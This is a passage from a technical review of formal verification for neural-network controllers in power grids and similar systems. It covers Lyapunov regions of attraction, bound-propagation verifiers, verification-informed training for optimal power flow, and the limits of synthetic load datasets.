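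The choice of the disturbance set W matters just as much, because an implausibly severe W can make every controller uncertifiable. For K to hold under uncertainty, engineers must require safety for every w in W. If they raise the town's possible peak from 140 to 145 MW, no amount of stored energy is enough, because the battery can deliver only 10 MW. K then contains no state from which the town can get through the peak.

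### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

Lyapunov functions let engineers find invariant sets without following the system step by step. They assign each state a number that falls as the system approaches an equilibrium x*, a state where it would stay. Without disturbances, write g(x) = f(x, π(x)) for the next state. A Lyapunov function V satisfies

V(x*) = 0, and for every other x in the region, V(x) > 0 and V(g(x)) < V(x).

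Engineers only have to check one step from each state, so errors do not accumulate over time as they do in the reachability loop. If V decreases on every step that starts in a set of the form {x : V(x) < c}, and no such step can take the state outside the region where they checked V, that set is invariant.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, define the domain of attraction as the set of all states that eventually converge to the equilibrium:

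D = {x : the state starting from x tends to x* as time goes on}.

They call any invariant subset of D a region of attraction, though other authors use that term for the largest such set. In one of their examples, a variable x changes at the rate −x + x³. It converges to 0 if it starts strictly between −1 and 1, stays there if it starts at −1 or 1, and moves away from 0 if it starts outside that range. The interval that includes both endpoints is therefore invariant but not a region of attraction.

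Power engineers use the same idea when they study faults. A fault pushes the grid away from its operating point. The generators stay in step only if the grid's state when the fault clears lies in the domain of attraction of an acceptable new operating point.

### From a disc to a square

Many verifiers can check a condition only over an explicit set such as a box, but the set where V is below c depends on V itself. Researchers have often used a two-step recipe to get around this. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, first verified that V falls everywhere in a box B. They then found the lowest value of V on the boundary of B, call it c, and certified the part of the box where V is below it:

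S_old = {x ∈ B : V(x) < c}.

They point out that B itself is not a region of attraction, because it is not invariant. The state can leave B even while V is falling.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, replaced the boundary value with a direct check on the next state:

S_new = {x ∈ B : V(x) < ρ}, with ρ chosen so that g(x) ∈ B for every x ∈ S_new.

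If x is in S_new, the next state g(x) is in B by the choice of ρ, and its V is still below ρ because V falls. So g(x) is also in S_new, and the set is invariant. The verifier has to show that for every x in B, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by at least a fixed fraction and g(x) stays in B. Bisection then finds the largest ρ that passes this check.

Their example has a two-coordinate state, dynamics x′ = x + 0.1u and controller u = −x, so x′ = 0.9x. It uses V(x) = x₁² + x₂² and the square B = [−1, 1]². V falls by 19% at every step. The lowest value of V on the boundary of B is 1, at the middle of each side, so the old method certifies the disc of radius 1, with area π. But multiplying any point in the square by 0.9 keeps it in the square, so the new condition holds for any ρ. Since V is 2 at the corners, choosing ρ above 2 certifies the whole square, with area 4.

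The gain in this example is 27%, but it grows quickly with dimension. In a six-dimensional version, the ball from the old method would fill only 8% of the box.

The new condition also avoids unnecessary work. The old recipe requires V to fall everywhere in B, even outside the certified set. For a drone model with six state variables, Yang and colleagues could always find violations of this requirement during training, so verification was impossible. With the new condition, they verified a controller in 1.1 hours. Their largest system had eight dimensions, which they describe as moderate, whereas a 118-bus grid has 236 voltage magnitudes and angles.

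### Can the state escape from the old set?

Yang and colleagues' second criticism is that the old set "is not guaranteed to be invariant". For a one-dimensional example, let B run from −1 to 1, with V(x) = x² inside it and V(3) = 0.5. The controller halves every state except 0.9, which it sends to 3. Halving a state cuts V to a quarter, and the jump cuts it from 0.81 to 0.5, so V falls at every state in B other than the equilibrium. The lowest value of V on the boundary is 1, so the old recipe certifies every state between −1 and 1. But a system that starts at 0.9 leaves B in one step. The recipe fails because it does not use the value of V outside B.

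The escape in this example depends on g being discontinuous at the jump. In continuous time a trajectory is an unbroken path, so it has to cross the boundary to leave the region. Liu (2026) uses this fact in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*. If V never rises above a level along a trajectory, the trajectory cannot reach a boundary where V is higher than that level.

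A discrete-time system can step over the boundary without landing on it, but a similar argument works if g is continuous and S_old is connected. The next states of all points in S_old then form a connected set, which contains the equilibrium inside B. If this set also contained a state outside B, some x in S_old would have its next state exactly on the boundary of B. V is at least c on the boundary, but V(x) is below c and V has to fall from x to its next state, which is a contradiction. Every next state therefore stays inside B with V below c, so S_old is invariant.

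Connectedness matters because V might also be low in a separate region inside the box, and a continuous g could map that entire region outside the box. The connected component of S_old that contains the equilibrium is invariant whether or not S_old is connected.

The criticism is therefore correct in general but matters little for the systems in the paper. Yang and colleagues assume continuous dynamics, and their networks are continuous too, so the old method is sound for the piece around the equilibrium. Their main improvement is the larger certified set. The criticism matters more for power grids, where relays and switches can change the state abruptly.

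### Including every successor

The criticism also does not fit some of the earlier work that Yang and colleagues cite. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) already required the next state to stay in the verified region. It took the lowest value of V over a ring around that region, wide enough to contain every state the system could reach in one step.

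Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, follow the same approach. They verify that V falls on a region X, choose a larger region X_outer that contains all one-step successors of X, and compute

c* = the lowest value of V on the part of X_outer outside X.

For any c below c*, the certified set consists of the states in X with V below c. From any state in this set, the next state lies in X_outer and has V below c*. Since V is at least c* in the part of X_outer outside X, the next state is in X and the set is invariant. The argument holds even if g is not continuous.

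In the example with the jump, X_outer must extend to 3. If V is at least 0.5 everywhere between the box and the edge of X_outer, the method certifies only states with x² below 0.5, which correctly excludes 0.9. The table compares the three ways of choosing the level of V.

| How to choose the level | Example with a jump | Example with x′ = 0.9x |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest V on the boundary of the box | −1 to 1, which is not invariant | Disc, area π |
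| Lowest V on a ring containing all successors | About −0.71 to 0.71 | Disc, area π |
| Next state must stay in the box | −0.9 to 0.9 | Square, area 4 |

The ring closes the gap, but the direct check is both sound and less conservative in these examples.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli also show how much the certified set can depend on the box an engineer chooses. After certifying controllers for an inverted pendulum, they verified successive rings around the original region without retraining the networks. With their best type of Lyapunov function, the average certified area grew from 132 to 821. The smaller figure reflected where they had stopped checking, since the controllers were already stable well beyond the original region.

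A certified set can also have a hole in the middle. V barely changes near the equilibrium, which makes its decrease hard to verify numerically, so Wu and colleagues exclude a small neighborhood of the equilibrium. They prove that the system reaches this neighborhood in finite time and, under further conditions, stays close to it afterward. A hole left by accident is more dangerous. Yang and colleagues found that the code Wu and colleagues used for one six-dimensional aircraft model skipped parts of the box, and the corrected code failed to certify the controller.

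All these sets also depend on the model f. Dai and colleagues used a neural network to approximate the dynamics of a drone with twelve state variables. In simulations, V always fell with the approximate model but sometimes rose with the original equations. The proof did not apply to the original equations, although the drone still reached its target every time.

### Controllers that see images

The methods so far assume that the controller receives the state itself. A controller with a camera receives an array of pixels, and its input domain is much harder to define. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using grayscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. With 256 shades of gray, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images.

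Almost all possible image arrays look like noise and correspond to no position on a runway, so they have no correct steering angle. If engineers included every array in the domain, they would have to assume that the camera could show anything at any moment, including an image that makes the network steer off the runway. The proof would fail because of inputs the camera never produces. The domain should instead be the set of images the camera can produce from some state of the aircraft.

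Yang and Rinard computed such a set from exact geometry, but a real runway has skid marks and changing light that no simple formula describes. Katz and colleagues learned the set from examples. They trained a generative model, a network that produces new images similar to its training data, on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. The generator G takes the aircraft's state s, consisting of its distance from the centerline and its heading, and two extra numbers z that stand for other variation, such as which part of a centerline dash is in view. The input domain becomes

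{G(s, z) : s ∈ S, z ∈ Z},

where S and Z are simple boxes.

They then connected the generator to the controller. The combined network turns s and z into an action, so it has four inputs instead of 128, and the reachability loop works as before. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank within 16 seconds to an invariant region near the centerline. From some states near the edge, with the aircraft pointing outward, the analysis could not rule out that it would leave the runway. Katz and colleagues think the aircraft probably has too little time to turn from those states. If so, the states lie outside the viability kernel, and no controller could keep the aircraft on the runway.

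The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. To test how well these represent the training images, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. They call the share of training images within a chosen distance of a generated image the generator's recall. Using this measure, they found that an alternative generator had learned to produce only views between the centerline dashes. A proof based on that generator would not have covered any image with a dash in the middle of the view.

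The first verification results showed that the generator often produced images with visible defects when z was near its limits. Katz and colleagues therefore made a questionable adjustment, reducing the range of each number in z from ±1 to ±0.8. Recall barely changed, which suggests that the adjustment removed mostly defective images and few plausible ones.

High recall does not prove that the domain is complete. The generator is unlikely to reproduce any training image exactly, so the certified domain may contain only images close to the training images. Katz and colleagues suggest adding small pixel changes to the generated images, which could bring the training images into the domain. Engineers would still have to choose how large a change to allow and collect evidence that images from the real camera fall within the enlarged domain. The training images also all came from one 200-meter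 stretch of a simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

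## Computed proofs over a chosen domain

The reachability and Lyapunov methods both rely on a verifier to bound a network's output over a set of inputs. Power engineers have used verifiers since 2019 to check networks that classify operating points or predict setpoints in a single step. The bounds depend on the network, the chosen domain and how long the verifier runs.

### An exact encoding of the network

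The networks in these studies are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit forms a weighted sum a of its inputs and outputs

z = max(a, 0).

The unit is off when a is negative and passes a on unchanged when a is positive. Both cases are linear, so engineers can describe the unit exactly with one extra variable b, which is either 0 or 1. If a always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, the description is

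z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ Ub and z ≤ a − L(1 − b).

Setting b = 0 forces z = 0, so the constraint z ≥ a permits only inputs with a ≤ 0. Setting b = 1 forces z = a, so the constraint z ≥ 0 permits only inputs with a ≥ 0.

With every unit written this way, an optimizer can search the domain for the input that causes the largest violation. This search is a mixed-integer linear program, and good commercial solvers exist for such problems. If the solver runs to completion, it returns the exact worst violation and an input that causes it.

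The town's network that levels off at 52 MW needs only one ReLU:

local output = 52 − max(100 − d, 0).

Suppose engineers certify it for demand d from 60 to 110 MW. With b = 1, demand is at most 100 MW and imports are always 48 MW. With b = 0, demand is at least 100 MW and imports are d − 52, which reaches 58 MW when demand is 110 MW. The worst violation of the 50 MW import limit is therefore exactly 8 MW.

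Each additional ReLU can double the number of on-off combinations, so a network with 150 units can have more than 10⁴⁵. A solver can usually rule out most of these without examining them, but it may still take too long to be practical.

### Faster bounds that can be loose

CROWN is a linear bound propagation method that avoids the on-off variables. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the unit's outputs at a = L and a = U, and the lower line is z = αa for some slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN combines these lines from the output back to the input, which gives a bound on the output that is linear in the input. A linear function is easy to maximize over a box, because the maximum occurs with each input at one end of its range.

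The straight lines can make a safe network look unsafe. Suppose a different network sets the town's generator to

local output = d − 48 + z₁ − z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ both equal max(d − 80, 0). The two units cancel, so imports are always 48 MW. For demand from 60 to 100 MW, however, the upper line allows z₂ to be as high as (d − 60)/2, and the best lower line allows z₁ to be as low as (d − 80)/2. Their difference can then be 10 MW, so the method bounds imports at 58 MW and reports a possible violation of 8 MW. The network that levels off really does exceed the limit by 8 MW, and an engineer who saw only the two bounds could not tell the networks apart.

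Branch-and-bound removes this error by splitting the problem into parts. If the verifier checks demand below 80 MW and above 80 MW separately, each unit stays either off or on throughout each part, so no approximation is needed and the bound drops to 48 MW. A large network may need an enormous number of splits, so engineers usually set a time limit and accept the bound the verifier has reached by then.

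A leading tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is the violation at most 4 MW everywhere in the domain?" Engineers turn these answers into a bound by binary search, starting with a range that should contain the worst violation and testing its midpoint. If the tool proves that the violation is at most the midpoint, they lower the top of the range to that value. If the check fails, they raise the bottom to it, and they repeat the test until the range is narrow. Giraud and colleagues also raise the bottom when the verifier runs out of time. A timeout does not show that a larger violation exists, so only the top of the final range is a guarantee.

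The verifier α,β-CROWN can be much faster than a standard mixed-integer solver. In *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023) tested a network with 1,000 ReLUs that solves the DC problem for a 300-bus grid. They let each load vary by 25% in either direction and checked whether any generator setpoint could exceed its upper limit. At the real limits, α,β-CROWN found a violation in under six seconds. When they raised the limits by 20%, it proved in 18 seconds that no violation was possible, while the mixed-integer solver had not finished after an hour.

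### The first proofs for power grids

The earliest grid study, *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019), verified classifiers that label an operating point safe or unsafe. It used the exact encoding to find the largest box around a chosen operating point in which the network's label never changes. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its networks were small and two of its four case studies used the simpler DC model, but one of its results is directly relevant to the choice of domain.

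A test on a 162-bus grid started from zero generation, which is unsafe because it leaves demand unserved, and measured how far the inputs had to move before the network first labeled a point safe. The distance was 59.4% of the input range, but the correct distance was 66.2%, so the network appeared to accept some unsafe points much too early. Generation has to equal demand, and one generator, called the slack generator, makes up any difference. When the domain was constrained to exclude inputs that would require the slack generator to exceed its limits, the network's distance rose to 65.2%, so most of the apparent error had come from inputs that could not occur.

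A similar problem arose on a 9-bus grid. The verifier found that the network classified almost the full output of a wind farm as safe, but only with the other generators and the one variable load set to zero. The slack generator could not have absorbed the surplus power. With the constraint in place, the network's maximum wind output was close to the correct value of 92.5%.

The study also shows why test-set accuracy is a poor substitute for a proof. A classifier for a 14-bus grid was right 99.8% of the time, but calling every point unsafe would have scored 99.0%, because so few points were safe. The verifier found a safe point that the network labeled unsafe after the inputs changed by only 0.5%.

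### Worst cases at the edge

In 2020, Venzke and colleagues extended the exact method to networks that predict generator setpoints for the DC problem. For seven grids, they compared the worst violation among 100,000 sampled inputs with the worst one anywhere in the domain. The figures in the table are averages over five networks, in megawatts.

| Grid | Generator limits, sampled | Generator limits, proved | Line limits, sampled | Line limits, proved |
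|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 buses | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 buses | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 buses | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

According to the abstract, the proved violations are up to ten times the sampled ones. The full results give an average ratio of 6.7 and a maximum of 32.7, for line limits on the 118-bus grid.

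Samples can miss much of the domain. Suppose 99 loads of equal size vary independently and evenly between 60% and 100% of their maximum. High and low loads mostly cancel, so total demand stays close to 80%. Hardly any of 100,000 samples would have a total below 75% or above 85%, but the proof has to cover every total from 60% to 100%. Venzke and colleagues found that the worst cases lay at the boundary of the domain. In about half of the 35 networks, the worst generator violation was at the slack generator, which absorbs the combined error of all the other predictions.

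The proofs were slightly less exact than the encoding allows. To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed 56.5% of the ReLUs as permanently on or off because they had never switched in the samples. If a fixed unit would in fact switch at some unsampled input, the encoding excludes that input from the search. The certified domain is then smaller than the stated one, and the true worst case could be even higher than the table shows.

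Their advice to train on a wider domain than the one in use rests on a test in which they certified unchanged networks over a narrower range of loads. They did not retrain a network on a wider range and compare the results. The test cut each load's range from 60–100% to 68–92%, which keeps 60% of the range for one load but only 0.6⁹⁹ of the volume for 99 independent loads, or about one part in 10²². Practically none of the 100,000 samples for the 118-bus grid would lie inside the smaller domain, so a controller certified there would have a much better guarantee that almost never applied to inputs like those in its training data.

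Later work tried to improve the networks themselves. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) kept the same range of loads but added the mathematical conditions for an optimal solution to the training objective. This let them train on inputs without computed solutions and could reduce the worst violations. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) then included the worst-case violation in training. Their method required a computationally intensive optimization at every step, which made it slow for large networks.

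### Proofs for the full AC problem

Giraud and colleagues replaced that optimization with CROWN bounds, which take little enough computation to use during training. At each step, they bounded the network's violations over the whole domain and added the average to the objective that training minimizes. They tested this verification-informed training on AC problems for grids of 57 to 793 buses, with every load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

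The study compared two neural network designs. A power network predicts the active power and voltage setpoints of the generators, and a conventional solver then calculates the rest of the grid's state. A voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus, from which engineers can calculate all other quantities without a solver.

The table shows violations of generators' active power limits in per-unit values, where 1 pu is normally 100 MW on these test grids.

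| Grid and design | Test maximum, standard training | Test maximum, verification-informed | Verified bound, standard training | Verified bound, verification-informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
| 118 buses, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 |
| 300 buses, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 |
| 793 buses, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 |
| 57 buses, voltage | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
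| 118 buses, voltage | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses, voltage | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses, voltage | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

On the 57-bus grid, which has a total load of about 1,250 MW, the power network never violated a generator limit in the test set, but the verifier could not rule out a violation of 2.37 pu (237 MW). Verification-informed training cut this bound to 1.31 pu. Across the four power networks, the reductions range from about 45% to 89%, although the paper's text gives them as 55% or more.

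All the verified figures are upper bounds, and some are very loose. Giraud and colleagues stopped the verifier after 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the two larger ones, often before branch-and-bound had finished. They say the problem is worst for the active and reactive power of generators on the larger grids, especially in neural networks with standard training. The bound of 3,820 pu is 382,000 MW, almost 30 times the total load of the 793-bus grid, and mostly reflects how poorly the calculation bounds that network's output.

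Since the test inputs are inside the domain, the true worst-case violation must lie between the largest violation in the test set and the verified bound. For the 118-bus voltage network, it is between 1.21 and 70.98 pu with standard training and between 1.48 and 2.32 pu with verification-informed training. The second range is much more useful to an engineer. But the ranges overlap, so they do not show that verification-informed training reduced the true worst-case violation, and the largest violation in the test set rose.

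The most striking improvement was on the 793-bus system, where verification-informed training reduced the bound on voltage violations from 53.0 to 0.35 pu, while the largest violation found in testing rose from 0.01 to 0.05 pu. The training clearly produced a neural network that a verifier can bound more tightly. It may also have produced a safer one, but these figures don't show whether it did.

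Giraud and colleagues argue that the remaining violations of generator limits matter less than violations of voltage or line limits, because an operator can cap a generator's setpoint. That is reasonable for the generator itself, but capping one setpoint shifts the missing power to other generators and changes line flows, so engineers would have to verify the network and the cap together.

### Closing the load range to a single point

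The clearest evidence on the choice of domain comes from a test in which Giraud and colleagues left the trained networks unchanged and narrowed the domain from both ends. For a parameter δ between 0 and 0.2, they certified loads x in the range

(0.6 + δ)x_max ≤ x ≤ (1.0 − δ)x_max,

where x_max is the load's nominal value. At δ = 0 this is the full range. At δ = 0.1 it runs from 70% to 90%, and at δ = 0.2 only the single point at 80% remains. They used the networks with verification-informed training and recalculated the bounds as the range closed.

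For the power networks, almost all the bounds fell to near zero. The largest remainder was for generator output on the 300-bus grid, at 5% of the original bound, which is still about 0.8 pu. For the voltage networks, large violations remained even in very small domains.

The difference comes partly from what the verifier has to calculate. A power network outputs the generator setpoints that the verifier checks, but a voltage network outputs the real and imaginary parts of each voltage. The verifier has to convert these into currents and then multiply currents by voltages to get power. It replaces each product with linear bounds, which adds more slack.

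Converting voltages to currents can also greatly magnify errors. On a line with a reactance of 0.0002 pu, a voltage error of 0.01 pu becomes a current error of about 50 pu. This affects both a voltage network's predictions and the bounds on them.

Giraud and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to loose bounds that did not converge. Loose bounds can explain violations in a small domain, but not when the domain is a single point, because every input is then known and running the network once gives the exact answer. A violation that remains there must be a real error, unless the verifier reused bounds from a wider domain. The voltage networks do make real errors. In the test set, the network for the 300-bus grid violated a generator limit by 3.70 pu.

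The power networks' good results also cover fewer requirements. The conventional solver computes their line flows and reactive power, and the verifier cannot analyze that solver, so the proof does not cover them. In the test set, the power network for the 300-bus grid exceeded a line limit by 1.77 pu after verification-informed training. A bound near zero for its generator setpoints therefore does not rule out an overloaded line.

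None of the networks became safer as the range closed, because their weights never changed and they would respond to every load exactly as before. The town's network with two canceling units shows how a bound can fall without any change in behavior. If engineers certify demand within h megawatts of 80 MW, the straight-line method bounds imports at 48 + h/2 MW:

| Certified demand | Bound on imports | Apparent violation | True maximum imports |
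|---|---|---|---|
| 60–100 MW | 58 MW | 8 MW | 48 MW |
| 70–90 MW | 53 MW | 3 MW | 48 MW |
| 76–84 MW | 50 MW | None | 48 MW |

In this case the violation was never real, and the smaller domain only made the proof easier. For the network that levels off, cutting the domain from 60–110 MW to 60–100 MW also removes an 8 MW violation from the results, but the network still overloads the circuits whenever demand reaches 110 MW. In both cases the engineer sees a better bound, although the controller has not changed.

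A smaller domain can improve safety if something keeps the controller from acting outside it. The town could use the network only when demand is between 60 and 100 MW and switch to a conventional solver otherwise. The safety gain then depends on the switch working reliably and the solver responding quickly enough. If demand often leaves the range, the town also loses much of the network's speed advantage.

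### Lines that stay in service

The large proofs all assume a fixed grid topology. Giraud and colleagues calculate the flows of a voltage network from a matrix that describes the lines in service. If a line trips, the matrix changes, and the proof no longer bounds the flows on the actual grid.

Chevalier and colleagues showed how to include outages in the proof, using a test grid with four buses and four lines and a network with four ReLUs. They gave each line a variable that is 1 when the line is in service and 0 when it is out, and allowed at most one line to be out. They trained the network on loads of up to 2 pu but certified it only up to 0.1 pu. An exact solver proved that the network respected the line limits in all six versions of the test, which differed in how strict the limits were. A faster method that used linear bounds without splitting succeeded in only two. A real grid has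 hundreds or thousands of lines, and each would add another variable to a problem that is already hard to solve.

### Combinations of loads missing from the data

The box that Giraud and colleagues certified includes many load combinations that hardly ever appeared in their correlated training data. Suppose engineers split the 57-bus grid's 42 loads into two groups of 21 before looking at the data. If every pair of loads has the 0.75 correlation used for training, the average loading of the two groups would hardly ever differ by more than 6 percentage points in 11,000 samples, but the box allows a difference of 40 points. The box also lets active and reactive power vary separately, so a customer could draw the maximum of one and the minimum of the other.

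One can read the resulting bounds as useful caution, because correlation describes how loads usually behave but does not physically prevent them from diverging. For example, a factory can shut down on a day when demand everywhere else is high. A guarantee over the box would still hold on that day, and engineers would not need to estimate the correlation.

Bad inputs can also lie close to the training data. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) describes a search for small changes to training points that cause large errors in a network that predicts AC power flows. Changing the voltage at a single bus by 0.04 pu could be enough. That network performs a different task, so the result does not show where Giraud and colleagues' worst cases lie, but it is a reason not to assume that they are all in remote corners of the box.

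If the worst cases are impossible, verification-informed training improves the bounds for inputs that never occur and makes the network less accurate on real ones. For the 793-bus voltage network, training took 28 hours instead of 20. The accuracy with which the network matched the active power demand at individual buses fell from 89.5% to 84.9%, and for reactive power it fell from 81.7% to 72.0%. These losses affect ordinary operating points.

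The effect of including implausible inputs in the domain depends on whether the proof succeeds. For the 57-bus voltage network, verification-informed training reduced the bound on line violations to zero over the entire box. That result holds for every subset of the box, including the load combinations that really occur, so the implausible inputs did not weaken the guarantee. The bound of 0.35 pu on the 793-bus grid is much harder to use, because the violation might occur on an ordinary day, only in an impossible combination of loads, or never.

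Engineers could learn more by adding constraints to the box, as Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis did with the balance of generation and demand. For example, they could limit how far each load may depart from the grid's average loading. This condition is linear, so an exact solver can handle it directly, and Chevalier and colleagues worked out how to include such conditions in the faster verifiers. If the bound then fell sharply, most of it would have come from unusual combinations of loads or from the extra slack that a larger domain creates. Finding an input that actually causes the violation would help to distinguish these explanations. The engineers would still need to justify the limit with records of how real loads vary together, because the training samples contain only the correlation that someone chose to put in.

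## Data studies of the operating points used for training and testing

Researchers have to decide how the loads in a dataset vary because few of them have access to data on real loads. Microsoft Research's *Building realistic electric transmission grid dataset at scale* explains that most countries, including the United States, treat realistic transmission data as critical infrastructure information and restrict access to it. A public test grid usually comes with a single snapshot of its loads, and researchers invent the other operating points. They then tend to split the invented data into training and test sets, so a mistake in how they invented it affects both sets and testing cannot reveal it.

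France's grid operator has released the real topology of its network, covering about 7,000 nodes, at five-minute intervals from 2021 to 2023. According to LF Energy's *OpenSynth Expands With D-GITT & RTE7000* (2026), the release contains no power flows or injections, so researchers can see which switches were open at a given time but not how much each substation was consuming. The release is accompanied by synthetic injections, which LF Energy describes as reconstructions from aggregated open data.

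*Power Grid Behavioral Patterns and Risks of Generalization in Applied Machine Learning* (Li, Drgona and colleagues, 2023) examines a full day of half-hourly data from a utility in the eastern United States. Total load stayed within 8% of its daily average, but individual loads behaved very differently from the total and from one another. In almost every half hour, some of the roughly 10,000 loads were at their daily peak. The topology also kept changing. Lines changed status 137 times and buses split or merged 46 times, nearly four changes per half hour, so a guarantee that covered only one exact topology would soon have stopped applying.

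### Why the total hardly moves

The usual way to generate operating points is to multiply each load in a grid snapshot by its own random number and then solve the optimal power flow (OPF) problem. *A Principled Framework to Evaluate Quality of AC-OPF Datasets for Machine Learning* (Baù, Perbellini and Grillo, 2025) lists 15 studies that use this method or a close variant. Five vary each load by up to 10%, eight by up to 20% and two by up to 70%.

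In *PGLearn*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) plotted the total demand produced by sampling each load independently on a 1,354-bus model of the European grid. The total covered only a very narrow range because high and low loads cancel, as they did in the samples that missed the worst cases in the formal proofs.

The grid has 673 loads. Suppose they are equal, and each is multiplied by a random factor spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2. The standard deviation of one factor is

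0.2/√3 ≈ 0.115, or 11.5%.

Total demand is proportional to the average of 673 such factors, so its standard deviation is

0.115/√673 ≈ 0.0045, or 0.45%.

Total demand is close to normally distributed, so about 99.7% of samples fall within three standard deviations of the mean, or roughly 1.3% of nominal demand. The box from which the loads are sampled allows the total to vary by 20%. Even a billion samples would almost certainly include none with total demand 5% above nominal.

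Real loads differ in size, which widens the spread somewhat, but Baù and colleagues point out that it still shrinks as 1/√n unless a single load dominates. On a grid with 10,000 equal loads, like the utility's, the recipe would rarely move the total by more than 0.35%, whereas the real total moved by up to 8% within one day.

Letting each load vary between zero and twice its nominal value does not solve the problem, because the standard deviation on the 1,354-bus grid is still only about 2.2%. Sampling evenly from a more complicated shape than a box does not help either, because in high dimensions most of the shape's volume lies near its center. Baù and colleagues found that OPF-Learn, which samples this way, gave no more diverse data than the simple recipe.

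Total demand largely determines which generators have to adjust. In a least-cost plan, most generators run at their maximum or minimum and only a few run in between. If total demand never changes much, the same few generators adjust in every sample. In the data that Baù and colleagues examined for five grids of 500 to 4,661 buses, at least 80% of generators had nearly constant output when loads varied independently by 20%. A neural network can score well on such data by learning one fixed number for most generators, but it would fail once demand rose enough to require a different set of generators to adjust.

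### A shared factor

PGLearn replaces the usual recipe with

load i = b × εᵢ × nominal load i.

The factor b is the same for every load in a sample, while each load has its own εᵢ between 0.8 and 1.2. Active and reactive power have separate values of εᵢ, so their ratio varies too. On the 1,354-bus grid, b ranges evenly from 0.7 to 1.1. The standard deviation of total demand is then about 11.5% of nominal, which is about 26 times what independent sampling gives. Any two loads have a correlation of about 0.55.

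The range of b is 40 percentage points wide on every grid. To set its limits, Klamkin and colleagues scaled up the snapshot in steps of 10% until they reached a case with no solution. This gave a range of 60% to 100% for the 57-bus grid and 90% to 130% for a model of the US Midwest. The limits depend on how much demand the grid can serve rather than how much its customers will use. The Midwest range leaves out every hour in which demand, apart from local noise, is below 90% of the snapshot.

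Klamkin and colleagues defend the approach by citing the practice of training a model on the range of demand forecast for the next day. Judging by the utility's data, a forty-point range is generous for one day but could easily be too narrow for a year. For the Texas and Midwest models, they also provide a year of synthetic time series, which is a better basis for a domain that has to cover all seasons.

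### Demand that the grid cannot serve

A PGLearn sample enters the training or test set only if solvers find a solution to the AC problem, the DC problem and a third version of intermediate difficulty. The rest go into a separate set of infeasible cases. Excluding these cases from training is reasonable, because a network trained to imitate a solver needs a solution to imitate. But excluding them from the test set means that the test scores don't measure how the network behaves in a shortage.

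A network produces a setpoint for any input. The town cannot serve more than 130 MW, but at a demand of 135 MW the network that levels off would still set the local generator to 52 MW, as it does on any busy day. That output does not show the operator that the plan is impossible. *PFΔ*, the benchmark for networks that predict power flows, accepts only inputs with solutions, and its designers know of no benchmark that tests whether a model can recognize an input that has none.

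Filtering can also remove solvable cases. PFΔ reports that a standard Newton-Raphson solver, run from its usual starting guess, converged on 95.2% of test cases for a 57-bus grid, 65.7% for a 118-bus grid and 43.4% for a 500-bus grid, although every case was solvable. These figures do not carry over to PGLearn, which solves a different problem with different software, but they show that a solver's failure is weak evidence that no solution exists. The cases it fails on are also likely to be the stressed ones.

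*GENCO* (2026) notes that OPF datasets also lack states outside normal limits, such as overloads, because every OPF solution respects all the limits. It introduces a data generator that adds such states for power flow problems. PFΔ allows them too, by dropping the limits on line flows and on voltages at load buses.

PFΔ also includes cases close to the point beyond which no solution exists. To find one, it starts from a solved case and raises all injections step by step toward 2.5 times their original values, solving again at each step and keeping the last point that has a solution. Models trained without such cases did poorly on them. Training only on these cases and the points just before them improved results there but reduced accuracy on ordinary cases, drastically for a model that learned only from solved examples. Raising all injections in proportion follows only one path to the limit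 from each starting point, so a shortage confined to one region could look quite different.

### Training on one distribution and testing on another

Three studies tested how much the choice of training data matters. Li and colleagues built realistic operating points for grids of 30 and 57 buses by dividing the loads into groups and giving each group a pattern taken from the utility's records. They held some of these points back for testing and used the rest as the basis for synthetic training data, which they generated in three ways:

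- every load multiplied by one shared factor
- each group multiplied by its own factor
- each load multiplied by its own factor.

All factors lay between 0.8 and 1.2. Over ten repetitions, the networks trained with one shared factor violated the grid's constraints most on the realistic test points, and those trained with independent factors violated them least. The networks trained on grouped data came second, even though that data had the same structure as the test points, so variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than a close match to the test points.

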